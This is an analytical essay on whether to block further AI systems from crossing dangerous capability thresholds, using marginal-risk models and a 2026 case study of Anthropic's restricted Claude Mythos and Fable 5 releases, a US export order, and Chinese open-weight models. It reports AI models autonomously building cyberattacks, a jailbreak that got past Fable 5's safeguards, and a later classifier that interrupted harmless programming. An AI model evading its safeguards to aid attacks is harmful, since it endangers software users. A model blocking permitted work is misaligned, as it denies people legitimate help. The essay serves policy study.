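# Is it worth stopping further AI systems from crossing a dangerous capability threshold?

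## What one more dangerous system adds

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, above which an AI system could help people cause mass harm or cause it by itself. Developers of the most advanced AI models began to publish such thresholds in late 2023, usually for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They promise to add safeguards if their own model crosses a threshold, and to delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. These promises don't address what anyone should do about the next developer, whose model may cross the same threshold a few weeks later.

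Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and its competitor OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack without human help in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. No model from before 2026 had completed it.

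When one model can already build a cyberattack alone and a second developer is about to have another, stopping the second model does nothing about the first. A government deciding whether to stop the second needs to know how much danger it would add to the danger already there, and how much people would lose by having only the first.

A further system is any AI system that would cross the threshold after the first one has. Blocking is any measure that stops or delays such a system. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what exists without it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to centre their calculations on marginal risk, which depends heavily on whether "what exists" includes other companies' models.

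### How developers and researchers set the line

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three things a rule can measure. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of harm. Capability is a better indicator, and developers can test for it. People care about risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation rules limit risk directly by requiring that any failure that prevents safe flight and landing have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour, but nobody can estimate AI risk with similar confidence. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to choose a capability threshold, and test models against it.

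Anterola and colleagues try to do this in a way that would apply to every company. For misuse they start from expected harm:

expected harm per year = number of attacks × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

The minimum trigger proposed for cyberattacks is that a model completes the whole 32-step attack at least once in a fixed number of attempts, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The rule must specify a budget because success keeps rising as testers allow more tokens, so a model that fails every time at one budget may succeed at a larger one. Small numbers of attempts also make the results uncertain. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and an earlier report on Mythos Preview gave three successes out of ten where the later one gave six. A government that wants to block models that cross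 the threshold will sometimes have to argue about whether a model has done so.

The same method can't yet produce a number for biological weapons, because sophisticated modern attacks are too rare to supply any data. Anterola and colleagues don't use expected harm for automated AI research, because nobody can list the ways faster AI progress would lead to damage. Instead, a model crosses their threshold if it makes AI progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate that Anthropic's progress up to Mythos Preview ran at 2.66 times its earlier trend, well short of the threshold.

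### What a government or company can block

A block can come early, by restricting the supply of chips or the training of a model, or later, by restricting the model's release, who gets access to it, or publication of its weights (its trained parameters). Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so nobody can recall it. Anterola and colleagues give rough figures for how much each form of release matters for a model at the level of Mythos Preview.

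| Who can use the model | Exposure, with public access set at 1 | Added cyber harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the developer's service | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | about 0 | under $0.01 billion |

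The exposure figures are the researchers' guesses, and the dollar amounts scale with an estimate of $500 billion for the world's yearly cybercrime losses. The true losses could be several times lower or twice as high. The calculation also leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI cancelled half of the added harm from phishing, fraud and ordinary malware, public access would cost $43.1 billion a year instead of $67.9 billion. The claim that public access to such a model adds more than $1 billion of expected harm a year holds despite these uncertainties. No one has measured whether vetting customers cuts exposure to a hundredth or less.

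The same figures make it easy to overstate what a further system adds. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a publicly available model that never completes the test attack would cause about $49.9 billion in harm a year, most of it from phishing and fraud. Crossing the threshold, up to Mythos Preview's level, adds another $18 billion. The total for a model at GPT-5.5's level is $55.9 billion. Each total compares one model with a world that has no AI, so adding two models' totals together would count much of the same phishing twice.

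How much harm the second model adds depends on who can already use the first. If criminals can already use a stronger model, a weaker one gives them little they lack. If the first developer has limited its model to vetted customers, keeping the harm to $0.32 billion a year, the public release of the second adds nearly the whole $55.9 billion. Blocking the second model is therefore worth more when the first is well guarded.

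### The balance

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, gives the basic test. A safeguard should reduce the expected damage from a model by more than the safeguard costs, and the costs include the delay or loss of useful applications. Applied to blocking a further system, the test becomes:

net benefit = Δp × C + T − (L + E + K + D)

Δp is how much the block lowers the probability of catastrophe, and C is the harm the catastrophe would do. T is the value of the time defenders gain, for instance to repair software before more attackers can search it for flaws. If a block only postpones a system, most of its value comes from T. The remaining terms count against the block. L is the benefit people lose by not having the further system, E is the cost of enforcing the block, and K is the harm from leaving power with the few who already have such a system. D is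 displacement, which happens when users or developers move to a system the restriction does not reach. That system may have weaker safeguards than the one they left.

Karnofsky looks for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion of damage. Lowering the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $1 billion, before accounting for any of the other terms. If the catastrophe is human extinction, the damage, C, is far larger, and people who put a dollar value on lives disagree about it by huge factors.

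The risks and benefits of releasing a second dangerous system should include only what it adds to the first, and people on both sides of the argument often overlook this. Someone who wants to block GPT-5.5 cannot count against it all the damage that AI-built cyberattacks might do, because Mythos Preview can already do some of it. Mythos Preview also finds software flaws, so someone who wants to release GPT-5.5 cannot credit it with all the flaws that AI will find and fix. A second system brings lower prices, a fallback when the first is unavailable, some skills the first lacks, and access for some users the first developer turned away. These additions can still be large, especially where the first developer serves few people, which increases both the risk and the benefit that the second system adds.

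Koessler and colleagues caution that the increase in risk should be measured in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a further system that doubles a tiny risk may matter less than one that raises a large risk by 5%.

### Systems that fail independently

Suppose that each system has the same probability p of causing a catastrophe over some period, say ten years, and that whether one does so has no bearing on the others. The chance that a given system does no such harm is 1 − p. The chance that n systems all do none is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Subtract the total for n − 1 systems and what remains is the marginal risk of the nth:

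p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The nth system matters only if no earlier system has caused the catastrophe, and the factor (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is the probability that none has.

| Risk per system | Second adds | Fifth adds | Tenth adds | Total for ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 points | 0.96 points | 0.91 points | 9.6% |
| 10% | 9 points | 6.6 points | 3.9 points | 65.1% |
| 50% | 25 points | 3.1 points | 0.1 points | 99.9% |

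When each system is fairly safe, the existence of others is almost no excuse for adding one more. If each has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the tenth adds about nine tenths as much risk as the first. The argument that "it is already out there" works only when the systems are very dangerous, because then there is hardly any safety left to lose.

In the 50% row, blocking the tenth system when the other nine exist lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and each of the ten developers can truthfully say the same about its own system. Yet blocking all nine further systems would cut the risk from 99.9% to 50%. Blocking any one system can look pointless when the others are treated as settled, even though the decisions together determine the outcome. Koessler and colleagues see the same danger in letting a company count its competitors' expected systems when it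 works out its own marginal risk, since each company may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The physician John Sotos applied this kind of model to engineered microbes in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). In his model, a number of people are able to end civilisation with a microbe, each has a small chance of doing so every year, and civilisation ends the first time anyone does. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) adds a superintelligent machine to this group. With 3,000 people and a yearly chance of one in a million each, civilisation has a median life of 231 years, and one more actor with the same chance shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and one more actor shortens it by less than seven hours. The loss shrinks with the square of the number of actors.

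The yearly risk from the 3,001st actor is almost exactly the same as from the first, even though Sotos's argument looks like a much stronger case for ignoring newcomers than the table gives. Avoiding that risk is worth less because a civilisation that escapes this actor is likely to fall to another before long. In the balance above, the argument lowers C and leaves Δp unchanged, so blocking one source of danger is worth more when other people are reducing the rest.

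Sotos's conclusion also assumes that the new actor is about as dangerous as the others. Within limits, an actor a hundred times as dangerous counts as a hundred actors. Sotos considers a machine with a 5% yearly chance of ending civilisation, which is equivalent to some 50,000 of the biologists. Adding that machine to the original 3,000 biologists in the same formula reduces civilisation's median lifespan from 231 years to about 13. A further AI system that is much more capable than the first, or has much weaker safeguards, should therefore have its own estimate of p.

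### Where independence breaks down

The risks from real systems are not independent. Developers who use similar training data and methods may build the same flaw into all their systems, so if the first system turns out safe, the second is more likely to be safe too. The risk the nth system adds is the chance that the earlier ones cause no catastrophe, multiplied by the chance that this one does, given that they have not. Suppose p = 10%, but the second system has only a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe if the first turns out safe. The second then adds 1.8 percentage points, instead of the 9 it would add if the risks were independent. If either all the systems would cause a catastrophe or none would, the second adds nothing.

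Shared flaws are a reason to worry less about later systems going wrong by themselves. They are less reassuring about misuse, because that danger comes partly from the users. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) stresses that advanced AI carries several separate catastrophic risks, and that solving the technical problem of making systems follow human intentions would remove only one of them. Learning that a takeover by a misaligned system is unrealistic may even raise the chance of catastrophic misuse.

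The formula's ceiling also applies only to a catastrophe that can happen just once, whereas ransomware attacks can happen every week. A second model that is cheaper, or available to people the first developer would have refused, brings more attackers, and the damage they do adds to the damage from existing attackers. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine attack scenarios and found that AI raised the estimated risk in seven. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase. The researchers warn against using their exact figures for decisions, but the finding fits the idea that a further system with no new abilities can still add harm by reaching more people.

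More systems also mean more owners, and one careless owner may be enough to cause harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers a group of well-meaning agents, any of whom can take a harmful step that affects everybody. Each agent judges the step's value with some random error and goes ahead if it seems good. In the paper's example, each has about a 16% chance of misjudging it, so with four agents the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half. Publishing a model's weights is a step of this kind. If owners' errors are independent, as in the example, each new owner adds somewhat less to that chance than the last: roughly 16 percentage points, then 13, 11 and 9. Once an owner mistakenly publishes the weights, anyone can run the system and no one can withdraw it, unlike a system that stays guarded.

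Competition can raise p itself. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models companies that race for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of losing control of AI. The main version assumes that, at a given pace of research, the total danger is the same however many companies there are, so all the added risk comes from companies speeding each other up.

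| Companies racing | Computing power each puts into research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 81% |

The third company adds 22 points to total risk and the fourth adds 6. The fifth adds none, because every company is already racing as hard as the model allows. When Gan gives each company a fixed danger of its own, total risk still rises with the number of companies in every case calculated, from one to five. The 75% is a starting assumption borrowed from a published scenario, so the risk levels are not very informative. The mechanism is more useful. An added competitor can push the others to race harder, so blocking a third developer might make the first two safer.

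In Gan's model, if every company published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that an industry-wide rule would set. The probability of catastrophe at that pace is about 6%. Actual publication is slower and less complete, and foreign rivals can read it too. The model also leaves out criminals who would use what the companies publish. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that secrecy always improves safety.

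### Four positions

People disagree about further systems mostly because they disagree about which of these terms are large. Those who would block further systems think that each one still adds serious risk and that defenders can use the time gained. Those who would let the capability spread and adapt to it expect some developers to get around any block, and would rather spend the effort on defences that work no matter who has the system. Others would restrict the strongest systems to a few companies or governments able to guard them, and accept the power this gives them. A fourth group would stop everyone, including the first developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes developers who fear a catastrophe and race anyway as "stuck in a collective action problem", which none of them can solve by stopping alone.

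## Claude Mythos, held back in April 2026 and ordered off the market in June

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic withheld its strongest models from the public. It released one of them in June, and three days later the US government ordered the model off the market. The episode involves three products with similar names.

| Model | Launched | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Vetted organisations that secure important software |
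| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | The same group, as an upgrade |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Anyone, with safeguards against hacking and biological misuse |

Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards.

### The restriction Anthropic chose

Anthropic had its first models of this strength in February, according to a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026), describes a model that had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance, and it built working attacks for many.

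Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven large partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The programme, Project Glasswing, later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

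Anthropic held Claude Mythos back to create a preparation window, the time defenders have before a capability becomes widely available. A May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that many companies will soon have equally capable models, and says that no company, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If someone released such a model without safeguards, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. This is the best argument for the restriction, and people outside the company accepted it. The independent developer Willison (2026) backed the decision on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

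### What defenders did with the time

By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version using Anthropic's previous best model. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Nobody has published how many of the 10,000 the partners have fixed. Anthropic's public record covers only open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. It leaves out repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make quietly to their own products, as the German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, preserves the May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals on its dashboard.

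| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

A patch counts once the maintainers release it, whether or not users have installed it.

The delay comes from people, because checking a possible flaw by hand is slow. By November, outside security firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports before they went to maintainers. Anthropic sent the rest straight to maintainers, who had to work out for themselves which flaws were real. Maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repair their own code move much faster. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was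 already on general sale.

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, considers the results a failure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes. According to KIberblick, the numbers differ because Garrity counted entries that Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while the 629 also include flaws that maintainers patched without answering the report. The higher number is a better measure of how much safer the software has become, though it is still small.

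Garrity's complaint about the burden on maintainers is harder to answer. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects a scanner whose findings they must check themselves. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), he had assessed 34 of Anthropic's 45 reports by early November. Of those 34, 19 described no vulnerability and 6 described minor ones. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real applies only to the 6,376 that outside firms have reviewed, about a sixth of the total.

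Garrity also argues that the danger was exaggerated, since attackers have used only two of the 442 published flaws that he credits to Anthropic. This is weak evidence. Defenders heard about these flaws before attackers did, so a successful restriction would also produce a low number. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670, which Garrity attributes to other people finding the same flaws while reports wait. Attackers could be among those people, which suggests some urgency.

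The sixteen-day window before GPT-5.5 went on sale was barely longer than the average time to patch one serious flaw. Most of the open-source repairs that outsiders can count came after it.

### Whether Mythos was the first across

If weaker models could already do what Mythos Preview did, the restriction protected nobody and kept a useful product from the public. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier called the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws "just not true".

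Much of the evidence for this view comes from AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the relevant code for two of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small or cheap models. His *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight recognised the flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including a model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was subtler, and only one of the eight explained it fully.

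At a reader's suggestion, Fort then showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one recognised every time that the flaw was gone, and most kept reporting it. A tool like this would overwhelm maintainers with false alarms unless something else checked its work.

Fort acknowledges a more important limit, which is that the models received the right piece of code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it inside a whole program. The security company Semgrep ran a harder version of the test, giving general-purpose models the files containing the two flaws and simply asking for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw.

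AISLE makes a stronger case with its complete system, which combines several models with software that directs the search and checks the results. AISLE found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it. Developers had already examined curl with several AI tools when Mythos Preview reported five flaws there as confirmed in May. After hours of checking, Stenberg accepted one, of low severity. The result at Firefox was the opposite, so Mythos Preview's advantage seems to depend a good deal on how thoroughly people have already searched the code.

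The case for Mythos Preview rests on its ability to exploit flaws once they are found. According to Anthropic's May update, it was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks. It also scored highest on two new academic tests of turning flaws into working attacks, although Anthropic had supported the development of both.

Whether Mythos was first depends on where the threshold lies. Cheap models could already recognise a flaw in code that someone else had picked out. Mythos Preview was the first to carry out a whole attack unaided, which is the threshold Anterola and colleagues propose. Its lead over other developers' models lasted weeks. By 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that a specialised version of GPT-5.5 outperformed even Mythos 5 on key tests.

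Part of Fort's argument supports the restriction, although critics usually cite AISLE's results against it. Fort thinks that Mythos's real advantage may be in devising working attacks, which defenders need to do much less often than they need to find, check and repair flaws. If so, Anthropic withheld the skill that would help attackers most, while defenders outside Glasswing could still do much of their work with models they already had.

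### The order of 12 June

By June Anthropic had a more selective way to restrict access. Fable 5 came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. At the launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Everyone could use Fable 5 for programming, research and office work, but only vetted defenders with access to Mythos 5 could use the model's hacking skills.

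At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access the Mythos and Fable models, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. This included Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

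The government has not published the letter. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters account of it, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. That evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given no specific details. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several flaws. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

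The government relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in the words of Lutnick's letter (quoted in Fortune, 2026). According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement. Fable 5 returned the next day, but many of Glasswing's foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5.

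Anthropic's main objection was about marginal risk. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when the company ran the Amazon requests on other models, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tried could reproduce the demonstration, even Anthropic's small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other people can repeat the test. If the result is right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already buy elsewhere. Anthropic added that a general rule of recalling products over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases by every leading developer.

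The government can reply that the Amazon jailbreak mattered as a warning. Fable 5's classifiers restrict the same model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without them. Anthropic had said at launch that British government testers, in a brief testing period, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. It also expected that someone would eventually find one. Because Fable 5 ran on servers Anthropic controlled, the company could switch it off while officials investigated. A pause of two or three weeks is worthwhile if the alternative is that a foreign intelligence service finds the universal jailbreak first.

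This argument would justify a short pause for testing, but it does less to justify the order's licensing by nationality. That rule shut out allied governments' defenders and Anthropic's foreign engineers, yet in principle did not restrict American criminals. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that requires a transparent process and technical evidence. Export law provided neither in June, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes using it to restrict access to a model as unprecedented.

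### What the order cost

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. They could still use its other models, so most of them had to use Opus 4.8 instead for about 19 days. For some tasks the difference between the two is large. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took one day to make a change to its code that would have taken a team more than two months. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses that had built the model into their own software might also need controls on which employees and automated systems could reach it.

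The order also hurt defenders, because Glasswing partners went at least two weeks without Mythos 5 while thousands of reported flaws were waiting for repair. When access returned, Fable 5 had a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless programming work more often, a drawback that remained after the order ended.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think the most serious damage was to trust. Foreign governments and companies learned that the US government could remove an American model overnight, so a sensible customer would look for one it cannot remove. They cite the Chinese developer Z.ai, which released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day, and Sakana AI in Japan, which advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". They also note that up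 to 70% of the technical staff at leading American AI companies were born abroad, so a ban on foreign nationals can prevent a company's own engineers from using its best model.

The episode gave Anthropic's rivals a sales argument, but nobody has shown how many customers switched because of it. Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the order. Chinese open-weight models had also been gaining users for more than a year. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that these models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. The order may have sped up this growth, but the figures don't separate its effect from that of low prices.

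### Both restrictions in the balance

The terms below are those of the net-benefit formula, and few of them have numbers attached.

| Term | Anthropic's restriction | The government's order |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of catastrophe (Δp × C) | Guessed | Guessed, and small if weaker models matched the jailbreak |
| Time for defenders (T) | Repairs partly counted, attacks prevented unknown | Negative for partners who lost Mythos 5 |
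| Lost benefit (L) | Four months without the models, value unmeasured | About 19 days without Fable 5, value unmeasured |
| Enforcement (E) | Vetting and support, including up to $104 million in credits and donations | Legal and engineering work, unmeasured |
| Concentrated power (K) | Early access mostly for large organisations, unmeasured | Two tiers of access by nationality, unmeasured |
| Displacement (D) | Some users went to GPT-5.5, number unknown | Foreign customers warned off, number unknown |

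Figures from Anterola and colleagues give a rough estimate of the harm the first restriction prevented. If Mythos Preview had instead been released on 7 April with no filters, it would have been the only public model above the threshold for sixteen days, adding harm at a rate of about $18 billion a year. For the next 47 days, from the release of GPT-5.5 until 9 June, it would have added only the difference in harm between the two models, about $12 billion a year. The total is roughly $2.3 billion. A filtered release would have done less harm, and the estimate leaves out the small chance of an attack far worse than ordinary cybercrime.

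The drawback of the restriction is the lost work that people could have done with the models between February and June. Amodei has described the loss differently, writing that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is a real loss to Anthropic and good evidence that the restriction was more than publicity, but it is a poor measure of the loss to society. Customers who bought GPT-5.5 instead still got a capable model, and OpenAI gained their business.

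On these numbers, the April restriction was probably worth having, mainly because it was easy to enforce, put the model to defensive use immediately and ended when Anthropic had a narrower safeguard. The case for it is weaker if Anthropic could already have released a well-filtered version in April. Anthropic says it could not, and no outsider has tested that claim.

The June order does worse in the same calculation. Suppose Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely and every criminal had known how to bypass them. If this caused $12 billion a year more harm than GPT-5.5, eighteen days of unrestricted access would have added about $0.6 billion in harm. An average loss of $3 for each of 200 million users would cancel out the benefit of preventing that, even without counting the weeks defenders lost or the damage to trust. The order probably prevented only a small fraction of the $0.6 billion,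 since the only publicly recorded jailbreak was narrow. However, these figures cover only criminals, and Lutnick's stated worry was foreign military intelligence, which might cause one very large disaster. If Fable 5 could have caused a $100 billion catastrophe, the order would have needed to cut its probability by 0.6 percentage points to be worth another $0.6 billion. The government has published no evidence of a risk that large.

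## The models that followed, and the attacks of October 2026

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos so that defenders could repair software before other developers caught up. Chinese companies that publish their models' weights largely determined how much time defenders had. One of them, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and a much stronger successor, GLM-5.3, in August. In October, so many critical software flaws came to light that people began to call the month "Black October". These months are the closest thing so far to a test of what happens when further systems cross a dangerous capability threshold, although nobody can know what would have happened without the new models.

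### The gap in July

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag, the time between the first system with a capability and a follower that matches it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, V4-Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and GLM-5.2, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

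The first set of tests had 70 short tasks, each needing one skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does. The easiest suited a technical person with little security knowledge, and the eight hardest required at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

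The second set used simulated networks, including the 32-step company network on which Anterola and colleagues base their threshold. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading model even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few networks. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long job, even if it has the skill for the next step. The networks also have no defenders watching them, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-guarded company.

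Together, the tests put the open models 4 to 7 months behind. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The true gap may be slightly smaller than the new figures, since the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

The later models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the company network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus attempt, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts don't help if the model gets stuck in the same place every time, but on the easier tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents.

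AISI's results were much less dramatic than the press coverage of GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the model rivalled Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at long tasks for about half the price. AInauten's *China’s Z.ai claims it can match Mythos on cybersecurity* repeated a report in The Verge that the model could match Mythos at finding some kinds of bugs. AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, both placed it level with models released before Mythos Preview.

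CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) includes ExploitBench, a test that gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and scores how far it gets towards a working attack.

| Model | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% |

The Verge's report could still be right, because recognising a flaw is a much more common skill than exploiting one, as Fort's experiments with cheap models had shown. But GLM-5.2 was well below the level of capability that had led Anthropic to hold Mythos back.

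### What a weaker model can add

A model can add risk without being the best at anything. The security writer Joshua Saxe made this case soon after the June release in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He points out that criminals who use a closed model leave a record with its developer, which can see their targets and methods if it later discovers them. Saxe thinks the risk of exposure had kept many attackers from using AI agents for long jobs. With GLM-5.2, they could run a capable agent on their own machines, where no developer could see what they did.

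CAISI's tests support part of this argument. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but it refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks with no stated criminal purpose. Saxe's claim that the model came close to GPT-5.5 overstated its ability. But to give more help to an attacker who had avoided closed models, GLM-5.2 only had to be better than earlier open models.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company had trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai judged the model dangerous enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access during that time. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a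 researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

Two weeks is very little time to prepare, since open-source maintainers take about that long to patch a single serious flaw. The delay may also have improved the safeguards on Z.ai's own service more than those on the version anyone can download. Z.ai described systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training that makes it refuse malicious tasks. People who run the weights on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring, and AISI warns that they can often reverse the training with little effort. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable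 of hacking. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills on 17 August, while Z.ai was still holding back the weights.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. The comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's lead, since the public version of Fable 5 passes hacking requests to a weaker model. Z.ai's figures put GLM-5.3 behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, with 54.4% against 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai also reported that the model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects.

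CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Twelve days later Anthropic rated its cyber capabilities close to those of Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, conclude that it can build complete exploits by itself, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict its own model. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

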